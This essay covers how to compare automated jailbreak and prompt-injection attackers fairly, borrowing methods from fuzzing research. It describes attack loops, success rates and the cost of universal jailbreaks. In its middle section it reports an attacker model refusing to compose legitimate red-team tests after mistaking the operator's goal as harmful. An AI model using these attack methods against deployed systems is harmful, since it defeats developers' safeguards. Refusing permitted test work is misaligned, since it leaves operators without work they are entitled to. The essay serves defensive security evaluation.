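# How to compare automated red-teaming agents fairly

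## Red-teaming agents, fuzzers and what a fair comparison needs

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before an outsider does. In AI, red teamers mostly look for two kinds of failure. The first is a language model giving help that its developer wants it to refuse, and an input that causes this is called a jailbreak. The second is prompt injection, in which an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) follows an instruction that a stranger has planted in something it reads. Human experts used to do most of this work by hand, but programs now do a growing part of it.

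An automated red-teaming agent, or attacker, is a program that searches for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. The target is the system it attacks, including its settings and safeguards. Many groups build attackers and report that their own finds more weaknesses than others do. These claims are hard for a safety team to check, because an attacker's results vary between runs and nobody has a complete list of the target's weaknesses to compare them against. Software testers have spent longer on the same problem with fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by running another program on a very large number of generated inputs.

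### One run of an attacker

Suppose the target is an assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages. The tester sets a behaviour, which is one unwanted outcome the attacker must bring about, such as the assistant forwarding a private document to an outside address. The attacker writes an input, sometimes starting from a prompt the tester supplied, and places it where the rules of the test allow, in this case the body of an incoming message. The target reads the input and responds. A judge, which may be another model, a fixed rule or a person, decides whether the response counts as a success. The attacker sees the verdict, and often the response as well, and keeps revising its input and trying again until it succeeds or its budget runs out.

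Each query to the target is one attempt. A run is one complete, independent execution of the attacker under a fixed budget. The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of behaviours for which the judge records a success.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that sends a prompt, observes the response and iterates toward a goal. OpenAI trained it against a collection of defender models, rewarding GPT-Red for causing a valid failure and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their task. Every training scenario had a threat model that defined what GPT-Red could control (part of a local file, a web banner, the body of an email) and what counted as success. A comparison needs to define both too, since an attacker that controls a whole web page has an easier job than one that controls a single product review.

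Attackers differ mostly in how they write and revise prompts. The simplest insert the request into a prewritten template. Repeated sampling sends the same request, or random variations on it, many times, since the target's responses vary randomly and one attempt may succeed. In other attacks, a second language model reads the target's response and rewrites the prompt. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) names several of these: PAIR refines a prompt repeatedly, TAP grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the poor ones, and Crescendo works up to the request over several turns. The paper's own system, from the security firm Dreadnode, belongs to the newest family, agents that choose among tools. An operator states a goal in plain language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods.

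The choice of attack family matters a good deal against current models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran four families of attack over 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises of the request almost never worked, and attacks that adapt to the target's answers accounted for most of the successes. There may be no best strategy overall among adaptive attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) broke down the results of its own red-teaming agent by attack skill and found that no single strategy dominated.

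The users in 2026 include model developers. OpenAI has used precursors of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.3, and Anthropic reports Mythos 5.1's results on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 toolkits that others can use, including Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak, Tencent's A.I.G and Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns.

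### The fuzzing loop and its copies

Fuzzing dates back to 1990. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure that most modern fuzzers follow. The fuzzer starts with a corpus of inputs, such as a few small video files if the program under test converts video. It picks one, mutates it (by flipping some bits, say) and runs the program on the result. If it observes something interesting, it keeps the mutated input, which can then be mutated again. It repeats this process until it reaches a goal or a time limit.

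Which inputs can count as interesting depends on how much information the fuzzer receives. A black-box fuzzer receives only whether the program crashed. A gray-box fuzzer also records which branches of the code the input exercised, so it can keep an input that reached new code without crashing anything. A white-box fuzzer analyzes the program's code itself. The extra information slows down each execution, so designers have to balance information against speed. They also choose different stopping rules. By default, libFuzzer stops at its first crash, while AFL, a very widely used fuzzer, keeps looking for different ones.

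Fuzzing researchers call a starting input a seed, which is different from a random seed, the number used to start a random-number generator. They call a run a trial or a campaign.

Some attackers copy this loop outright. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a pool of human-written jailbreak templates. It selects one, has a language model alter it in one of five ways, combines the new template with a forbidden question and queries the target. If the judge finds the response harmful, LLM-Fuzzer adds the template to the pool; otherwise it discards it. The loop ends when the attacker uses up its query budget or meets another stopping criterion. Yu and colleagues wanted automation because hand-written templates stop working over time. They show one that worked on a version of GPT-3.5 and failed after an upgrade. They also had to change the selection rule, because a rule that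 always favours the most successful templates soon selects only a handful of them, which makes the attacks less varied.

Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTFUZZER*, apply the fuzzing loop to prompt injection. Their attacker learns only whether an attack worked, and they warn that such sparse feedback may reduce fuzzing to random search. AgentFuzzer therefore uses a substitute for code coverage. It tries each new prompt on a set of tasks and scores it by a weighted sum of the share of tasks on which it succeeds and a bonus for success on tasks where earlier attacks had failed. Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, instead grade every response from 0 to 100 and use the grade to direct the search. After a score below 50, their system moves to a different part of its corpus. After a middling score it tries close variants, and after a score from 80 to just under 100 it applies heavier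 mutation. At 100 it treats the area as exhausted and moves on.

Side by side, the two loops look like this:

| Step | Fuzzer | Attacker that copies the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting corpus | Input files | Prompts or templates |
| Choose | Often favours inputs that reached new code | Favours prompts that scored well, with some allowance for variety |
| Mutate | Flips bits, replaces data | A language model rewrites the text |
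| Execute | Runs the program | Queries the target |
| Observe | A crash, and perhaps the branches taken | The judge's verdict |
| Keep | Inputs that crash the program or reach new code | Inputs that succeed, or that succeed on a new task |
| Stop | Goal or time limit | Goal or query budget |

Red-teaming agents run a loop similar to a fuzzer's, and much of the difficulty of measuring them is the same. In both, every choice and every mutation involves chance, and the starting corpus influences everything that follows. On these points, red-teamers can borrow from fuzzing with little change.

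### Where the analogy breaks

A crash is hard to dispute because anyone who has the input can usually reproduce it. Some memory errors leave the program running, and Klees and colleagues compiled one of their test programs with extra checks to catch these. A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. *GreyZone* (2026), which deals with red-teaming services for agents, points out that a reply that seems to comply does not establish that the agent carried out the action, and that an effect elsewhere in the environment may leave no trace in the reply. Targets that act in the world can sometimes provide evidence closer to a crash. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, for example, the attacker can check the recipient's inbox to see whether the message arrived. No comparable check is available when the unwanted outcome is harmful text.

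Software bugs are also easier to tell apart than a model's weaknesses. A weakness is one underlying cause of misbehaviour, which many different inputs may trigger. In software, the cause usually has a location in the code. Klees and colleagues could match crashing inputs to the code change that stopped the crash, and they traced 57,142 inputs that a popular heuristic had treated as distinct to just nine fixes. Even so, they call what counts as a distinct bug subjective. When a jailbreak template stops working after a language model is upgraded, there is no edited line to point to, because retraining changes a great many parameters at once. Two prompts that stop working after the same upgrade may or may not have shared a cause.

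Attacking an AI model takes much longer than running a small program on one input, so advice from fuzzing that assumes dozens of day-long runs needs some adapting. To find those nine fixes, Klees and colleagues ran each of 57,142 inputs on 812 versions of the program, more than 46 million executions for one side analysis. Nobody tests AI agents on that scale. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a comparison of several attackers, allows each attack up to 500,000 input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 50,000 output tokens and 600 seconds. Two attackers with ten runs each on 100 scenarios would make 2,000 attacks, which would take about 330 hours if each used its full time and they ran one after another. Attacks on a plain chat model are quicker, though still slow compared with running a small program. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one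 operator using the Dreadnode agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in roughly three hours, or one every 16 seconds.

Randomness also comes from different places in fuzzing and red-teaming. In fuzzing, nearly all of it comes from the fuzzer. The program normally does the same thing each time it gets the same input, which is why developers can use a crashing input to debug. A language model usually samples its response, so a prompt that works one time in five will usually look like a failure if it is tried only once, and a prompt that succeeds once may not succeed again. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore reports a reproducibility rate, which measures whether a vulnerability can be triggered again in independent trials. If the judge is also a language model, it adds more variation, as Pai and colleagues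 concede. Fixing the attacker's random seed doesn't remove the variation from the target or the judge.

Unlike a fuzzer, a red-teaming agent can also refuse to attack. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running the Dreadnode agent sometimes refuses to compose a legitimate test because it mistakes the operator's goal for a harmful one. For that reason, the Llama Scout study used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. A measured success rate therefore depends on both the method and the model that runs it, and swapping the model may change the ranking.

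### Two questions, and a recipe for the first

People use an attacker's results to judge whether it is stronger than another attacker and what it has left unfound in the target. OpenAI reports that in a replica of a published prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded on 13%. This is evidence that GPT-Red is the stronger attacker, provided both sides had comparable access and numbers of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is good evidence that the model resists GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence that it resists other attackers. OpenAI also reports that as it continued to scale up the training, it found new threats that break existing models.

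Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly. Fuzzing research faced similar criticism eight years earlier, when Klees and colleagues examined the evaluations in 32 papers from 2012 to 2018, each of which proposed an improvement to fuzzing. They found a problem in every evaluation. They then used more than 50,000 CPU hours to compare AFL with AFLFast, a newer variant, and showed that such problems could lead to a wrong conclusion. Chance differences between runs, the choice of starting files and duplicate crashes all distorted the results.

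Their recipe for showing that fuzzer A beats fuzzer B has five parts, and each has a plain equivalent in red teaming.

1. A compelling baseline. For an attacker this means a strong existing method, with an equally capable model behind it.
2. A sample of targets that represents the population the claim is about. Success against one mid-sized open model supports a claim about that model.
3. A performance metric, ideally the number of distinct bugs. ASR is the usual substitute in red teaming, and it counts behaviours, which is a different thing from counting weaknesses.
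4. Meaningful settings, above all the starting inputs and the length of the run. Equal caps are easy to get half right. *Agent Hacks Agents* gives all methods the same judges and the same limits per attack, but each method's own stopping rule helps determine how many queries it spends on discovery, so a reader has to take the query counts together with the success rates.
5. Enough runs of both A and B to show the spread of results, and a statistical test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

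The last item is the easiest to skip. Pai and colleagues compare three versions of their system to show that it needs both exploration and mutation, but they run each version only once, for ten steps. The mean scores are 79.8 for the full system, 54.8 for mutation alone and 42.9 for exploration alone, and single scores in the exploration-only run range from 3.3 to 100. The full system may well be the best of the three, but one run of each version cannot establish that. The shared random seed does not help, because the target's responses still vary.

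These problems persisted in fuzzing research after the recommendations were published. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers from leading venues between 2018 and 2023, found a surprising disregard for existing guidelines on statistical tests. Its researchers also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers but could not fully support them.

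## What a success rate measures and how the number of attempts changes it

Enough runs and a proper statistical test can show that two success rates differ by more than chance, but not that they measure the same thing. A reported success rate of 65% is an estimate, computed from one set of prompts, responses and verdicts. The estimand is the true quantity being estimated, such as the attacker's chance of success on any behaviour of that kind. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. If the researchers had instead counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other, the estimands would have differed, and neither a statistical test nor more patients would have made the comparison valid.

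In red teaming, the estimand (the quantity a success rate is meant to estimate) depends on the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a threat model with three parts. The success criterion defines which responses count as misbehaviour. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the claim covers. The conditions are everything else that shapes the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access to the target. An actual test only approximates the first two, using an imperfect judge in place of the criterion and a list of behaviours in place of the population. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates have conceptual coherence if comparing the true quantities behind them would support the tester's claim.

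The list of behaviours tested can undermine a claim based on a success rate without anyone noticing. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed part of a published set of 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. They found that only one of the ten requests about politics would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Comparisons between categories are also unreliable, because nobody has checked that the requests about hate speech are as hard to get answered as the requests about adult content.

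The name "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate counts behaviours, and an attacker may make hundreds of attempts at each. Definitions also vary in whether the attacker must use one prompt template for all behaviours or may write a new prompt for each. They differ too in whether the tester scores the attack on the behaviours the attacker practised on. Papers also use the same label differently. In the paper on GPTFuzzer, an attacker that copies the fuzzing loop, "Top-1" means the success rate of the single best template, but Chu and colleagues use it for attacks that may differ from one behaviour to the next.

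### From one attempt to many

Take a single behaviour and suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

ASR@K is the share of behaviours with at least one recorded success within K attempts. Its expected value is the average, across behaviours, of the probability of at least one such success. When K is 1, that probability is p, the behaviour's chance of a recorded success on a single attempt, and the average of p is the one-shot ASR.

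Suppose attacker A succeeds with probability 0.2 on every behaviour, while attacker B always succeeds on a fifth of the behaviours and never on the rest. Both score 20% with one attempt. With ten attempts, A scores 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, while B still scores 20%. Someone with only one try has no reason to prefer either attacker, but someone with ten should choose A. A developer who wants a reproducible failure to debug would still prefer one of B's. The one-shot rate alone therefore only loosely constrains ASR@K. For a given one-shot rate, ASR@K is highest when every behaviour has the same p and lowest when each p is either 0 or 1.

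The formula works for an attacker that sends the same request repeatedly, but not for one that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, because that attacker's chance of success changes between attempts. ASR@K is defined the same way for both, but the tester has to measure it directly for the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues found something close to the contrast between A and B in a real model. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, 49 times each, under dozens of sampling settings. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all of them, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up to a much larger chance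 over 49 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran this experiment because of a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates on that model of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG. GCG is an attack that uses the target's gradients to search for a suffix to add to the request. For their own method, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search and judged a single response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer match would have been to count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search had worked.

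Repeated sampling of the unmodified request is also a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but they tried the unmodified request, their baseline, only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate. A new method that gets K tries should have to beat K tries of the unmodified request. Best-of-N, which makes a random change to the text of the request before each attempt, is a baseline that is harder to beat.

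Llama 2 dates from 2023, so 83% is not a reasonable expectation for a current model. The arithmetic still applies to any target whose responses vary, and newer experiments show how much it matters with more sophisticated attackers.

### Eleven attackers with the same number of calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attackers the same cap on calls to the target. Three use fixed templates, one is Best-of-N, and the other seven have a language model write their prompts. Those seven all used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that none could score higher by having a better model write its prompts. Each response from the target counted as one call, including refusals, responses during an attacker's warm-up, and every response in a batch. An attacker stopped working on a behaviour when it first succeeded or reached the cap.

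On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 200 text behaviours of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls. At 100 calls it trailed by 91.5% to 96.0%. Put as counts, TAP was 34 behaviours ahead early on and nine behind at the end. Nine out of 200 is a thin margin, and He and colleagues did not rerun the attacks to see how far it would move. But the same overtaking appears in their averages over five targets on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench:

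| ASR within the budget (%) | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

Only ReNeLLM keeps the same rank at every number of calls. PAIR is last of the five methods at one call, second among the other four at five calls, and last again from 30 calls onwards. Rankings also differ between targets, which averages hide. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, TAP was still ahead of Best-of-N at 100 calls, with a success rate of 85.0% compared with 54.5%.

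If Best-of-N had the same chance of success on every HarmBench behaviour, the formula would put that chance at about 11% per call, given its 43.5% success rate at five calls, and it would have broken virtually every behaviour by call 100. Instead, eight remained unbroken. With TAP, 17 remained unbroken, although TAP broke the easier ones faster.

He and colleagues also measure speed by the average number of calls to the target, counting each failed behaviour as the full 100 calls. In the HarmBench comparison, TAP averaged 16.2 calls and Best-of-N averaged 27.4. TAP's 17 failures account for more than half of its average. When the methods succeeded, TAP needed about eight calls and Best-of-N about 24.

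Simple methods performed well. A single template from CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, succeeded on 62% of behaviours on the first call to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. PAIR and Best-of-N were both still below 62% after ten calls. Best-of-N did much worse against newer models. With 20 calls on JailbreakBench, it reached 7% on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TAP reached 50%, 12% and 43%. TAP therefore beat the random baseline, Best-of-N, on these models at 20 calls, but a tester could only learn this by running both.

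The budget still matters on more recent targets. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports an attacker that succeeded on 14% of behaviours against Claude Haiku 5.5 with five calls and on 31% with 40. TAP succeeded on 25% with 40 calls. Comparing the first attacker's five-call score with TAP's 40-call score would wrongly rank TAP higher. Against five open models, the first attacker's success rate rose only from 84.4% with ten calls to 86.8% with 40, because it had little room to improve.

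### What to count as the budget

Researchers disagree about which unit to use when setting equal budgets. He et al. argue for calls to the target. Every attacker without access to the target's internals has to make these calls, and anyone can count them. They are also limited in practice, since commercial providers cap the rate of calls and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious ones.

A count of target calls leaves out the work an attacker does before it queries the target. ReNeLLM, for example, rewrites a request repeatedly until a filter accepts the result, and only then sends it. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and JailbreakBench, it passed 60% success with a cap of one target call, but called its own model an average of 17.5 times per behaviour. PAIR needed a cap of 13 target calls to pass 60%, but averaged only 7.1 calls to its own model. At 90% success, ReNeLLM needed four target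 calls and 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 target calls and 20.0 attacker calls. Because the method with fewer target calls made more attacker calls in both comparisons, He and colleagues count attacker calls separately instead of adding them to target calls.

Other papers, such as *Break Me If You Can* (2026), count any calls to the attacker's model as well as calls to the target. That paper leaves out calls to the judge and averages the query count over successful jailbreaks only, so its "ten queries" are not equivalent to ten target calls in *Fair ASR*.

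Calls also differ in size. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements published attacks, measures tokens per query and finds that PAIR has a high success rate but uses many more tokens than some rivals. The paper also argues that forcing a shared budget on every attack may move a method away from the settings its designers intended, so the benchmark runs each attack as its own paper specifies. This is a sensible way to check whether published results hold up, but it doesn't show which attacker achieves more with the same resources.

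In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) prefer to count computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. Running a model over a text takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, so a response of 250 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion. Counting FLOPs puts very different attacks on one scale, whereas counting steps treats a step of each attack as equal. At each step, a template attack asks the target for one response, PAIR also runs an attacker model, and GCG tries out 128 candidate suffixes on the target and computes a gradient.

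Against the base version of Tulu 3, before its developers trained it to follow instructions or refuse, all three attacks reached a 100% success rate within ten steps. But to reach 50%, the template attack needed an average of 9.2 trillion operations and GCG needed 59.3 trillion, 6.4 times as many. Between the smallest and the largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the computation needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. In March 2026, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also found prompt-based attacks more efficient than optimization-based ones.

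Ehghaghi et al. argue for counting FLOPs because the count does not depend on the hardware and can be converted into energy, time or money by applying a factor. They concede that it ignores practical limits such as memory speed and how well an attack runs in parallel. He et al. raise two stronger objections. Outsiders don't know the FLOPs of a closed model, and attacks that use the same amount of computation can differ greatly in their exposure to the provider's monitoring.

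FLOP counts also leave out human preparation. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which argued early on for counting the computation of every model involved in an attack, acknowledges that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no computation. Counting calls to the target leaves out preparation too, since CodeAttack's first call already benefits from the time its designers spent on the template.

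Money is the easiest unit for an outsider to understand. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of several models. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are fixed attacks that each work on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures show relative difficulty, not an absolute price.

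A simpler way to measure the budget used per success, in any unit, is to divide the average budget used per behaviour by the success rate, as *TRACE* (2026) does. The result doesn't depend on the number of behaviours tested, but it can depend on the cap. Attacker A from the earlier example uses five calls per success whatever the cap. Attacker B also uses five when the cap is one call, but 41 when the cap is ten, because it then uses ten calls on each of the four-fifths of behaviours that it can never break.

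The unit used to measure the budget can change which attack is best. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) considers an attacker that can either write a new random variation of a prompt or ask for another response to one it has already sent. If the budget is a number of calls, the attacker should always write a new variation. If the budget is computation, asking for another response uses less of it, because the target has already processed the prompt. The best number of responses per variation then ranges from about one to nine, depending on how much computation it takes to process the prompt.

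Each camp's unit fits the targets it studies. For a model behind a commercial interface, target calls are the sensible main budget, with attacker calls and money reported beside them. For an open-weight model, computation is the real constraint, because anyone who has downloaded the model can query it without limits or monitoring.

### Early stopping and the shape of the curve

Testers usually stop work on a behaviour at the first recorded success, which saves money. They can still draw the whole curve if they record which attempt succeeded. ASR@5 is then the share of behaviours for which an attack succeeded within five attempts, and the same method works for every budget up to the cap. However, it may understate how well attackers that plan ahead would do on a small budget. AutoDAN-Turbo, for instance, uses its first calls to warm up, so its score at five calls in a run of 100 may be lower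 than it would be if its operator had set it up for five.

Early stopping also discards information. If attackers A and B both break a behaviour at the first attempt, their records for it are identical, and only repeat trials of the successful prompts would tell them apart. A higher cap on attempts gives the judge more chances to record a false success.

Which of two fuzzers finds more crashes can depend on how long they run. Klees and colleagues started AFL and AFLFast from the same three files on nm, a small programming utility. After six hours, AFLFast had found a median of four crashes and no run of AFL had found any. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to eight. Both differences were statistically significant, so a six-hour experiment would have given a confident answer that the 24-hour results reversed. On another program, AFL's median was still zero after 13 hours and reached 40 within the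 next seven. Such jumps can occur because bugs are often concentrated in particular parts of a program, and a fuzzer can't find them until it reaches those parts. Klees and colleagues acknowledge that the swings might be smaller if bugs were counted instead of crashes.

"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" recommends running fuzzers for at least 24 hours and plotting results over time, because the plot of a long run also shows the results at shorter times. The paper also considers summarising each plot by the area under it, but concludes that this can't replace the plot, because a fuzzer that finds five crashes at a steady rate may have a larger area than one that finds ten just before the run ends.

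The same objection applies to average target calls, which is the area above the ASR curve. Suppose the cap is ten calls. One attacker breaks half of the behaviours on its first call and none afterwards. Another breaks a tenth of the behaviours on each call, until none is left. Both average 5.5 calls, but the first ends at 50% ASR and the second at 100%.

Summaries based on a threshold can also hide differences between attackers that don't reach it. On a version of Tulu 3 trained to follow instructions, neither PAIR nor GCG reached 50% success within ten steps, so Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation needed to reach it as infinite for both. Yet PAIR's success rate rose about seven times as much per unit of computation as GCG's. Curves can also cross when the same attacker is used on different targets. Under PAIR, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was easier to break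 than the ordinary version when the attacker had little computation, and harder when it had more.

A success-rate curve stops at the largest budget tested, although Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to predict how it continues. Within the tested range, readers can redraw the curve only if the testers kept enough detail. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. The researchers had to run new experiments for their case studies because the existing logs were too coarse. If a log recorded the verdict on every attempt and the tokens and attacker calls used up to that point, readers could recompute the comparison at another budget or in another unit.

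## Run-to-run randomness and how many runs a comparison needs

A success-rate curve from one run describes only that run, and the next run of the same attacker may go quite differently. Klees and colleagues give an example from fuzzing. On nm, a small programming utility, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, which would suggest that AFL was better. But over 30 runs of each, the median was about 400 crashes for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast.

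Of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed, 17 did not say how many runs they made, which probably means one. Of the 15 that made several, 12 did not report how much the results varied. Habits have only partly improved since. Of the 150 later papers reviewed in *SoK*, 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, 63% had no statistical test and 73% had no measure of uncertainty. Research on AI agents has the same problem. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examines 171 published results for methods that improve an agent by automatically rewriting its prompts, skills or memory. Only six averaged over more than one run of the method, and none included an estimate of the variance.

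### Where the variation comes from

An attacker's random choices can shape a whole run, because an early success may steer everything it tries afterwards. The target's responses also vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Responses were judged as refusal, partial help or full compliance, and 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one verdict. Requests about copyright were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same verdict, while no self-harm request was that unstable. The amount of noise therefore depends partly on which behaviours are tested.

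The judge adds more variation on some benchmarks than on others. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which always uses the same three models as graders, the variance from sampling new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from grading. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 73% of the variance to the choice of judge, alone or in combination with other factors. These results are compatible because the first benchmark never changed its judges. Repeated runs average out one judge's random variation but not its systematic errors, which can be larger. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeat verdicts from one judge.

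The computers that serve a model can also add randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two agent frameworks on 500 programming tasks, running each combination ten times at each of two temperatures. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Rounding differences, parallel processing and the way a server groups requests can all change which token ranks as most likely. Runs in the study often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies.

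Finally, a different list of behaviours would have given a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Data noise doesn't matter if the claim covers only the listed behaviours, as with a company's fixed release checklist. It matters if the claim extends to other behaviours of that kind, and rerunning the same list will never reveal it. For example, *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could trick AI agents into sending money or revealing private data in 160 Chinese-language scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 27 scenarios (16.9%) against GPT-6 and 29 (18.1%) against GPT-5.4, and another set of 160 could easily have reversed the order.

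### Why fixing the random seed does not help

Fixing the random seed may not make runs more consistent. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues (2026) ran the fuzzer AFL++ on 20 programs for 23 hours at a time, at least 80 times per program, with a fixed seed and a rule that made it take inputs from its queue in order. They compared these runs with at least 50 runs per program under the default settings. The number of inputs that AFL++ executed, relative to its average, varied about as much with a fixed seed as without one.

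Small disturbances can grow into large differences between fuzzing runs. Fuzzers descended from AFL give more time to inputs that run quickly, so a tiny timing difference can change which input they mutate next. Zhang and colleagues traced one divergence to a system call that occasionally failed inside a program that AFL++ had rated as perfectly stable. The failure caused AFL++ to keep an input in some runs and discard it in others. Even when they fuzzed an empty program on their own server, the number of executions had a standard deviation of 1.8% of the average.

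Red-teaming agents can show the same effect, because many of them base each new prompt on the target's last response. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of requests changed verdict between seeds even at temperature 0, although judge noise accounts for some of these changes. Commercial services vary too. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. Repeat answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

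Another drawback of lowering the target's temperature is that it changes the target. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a model whose chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness in each answer but triples the variance between questions, which asking the same questions again can't reduce.

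Even perfect repeatability would not remove the effect of chance, since a run that anyone can reproduce exactly is still only one run. If a seed happens to be lucky for attacker A, reusing it repeats the same lucky result. Giving attacker B the same seed doesn't cancel this out, because B uses the random numbers for different choices. Testers should record seeds so that others can investigate a result, and use a different seed for each run.

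### Do seeds affect the ranking of attacks?

Monteuuis and colleagues give different advice. In their main experiment, they ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) with five random seeds against open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. To measure consistency, they counted a jailbreak only if the judge returned a verdict of "harmful" k times in a row, for k up to 10.

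| Change in the test | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| Ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Judge's temperature raised from 0 to 1 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Target's temperature changed between 0 and 1 | Moves by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Different seed for the attack | Moves by at most 20 points in most set-ups, but by 50 in one |

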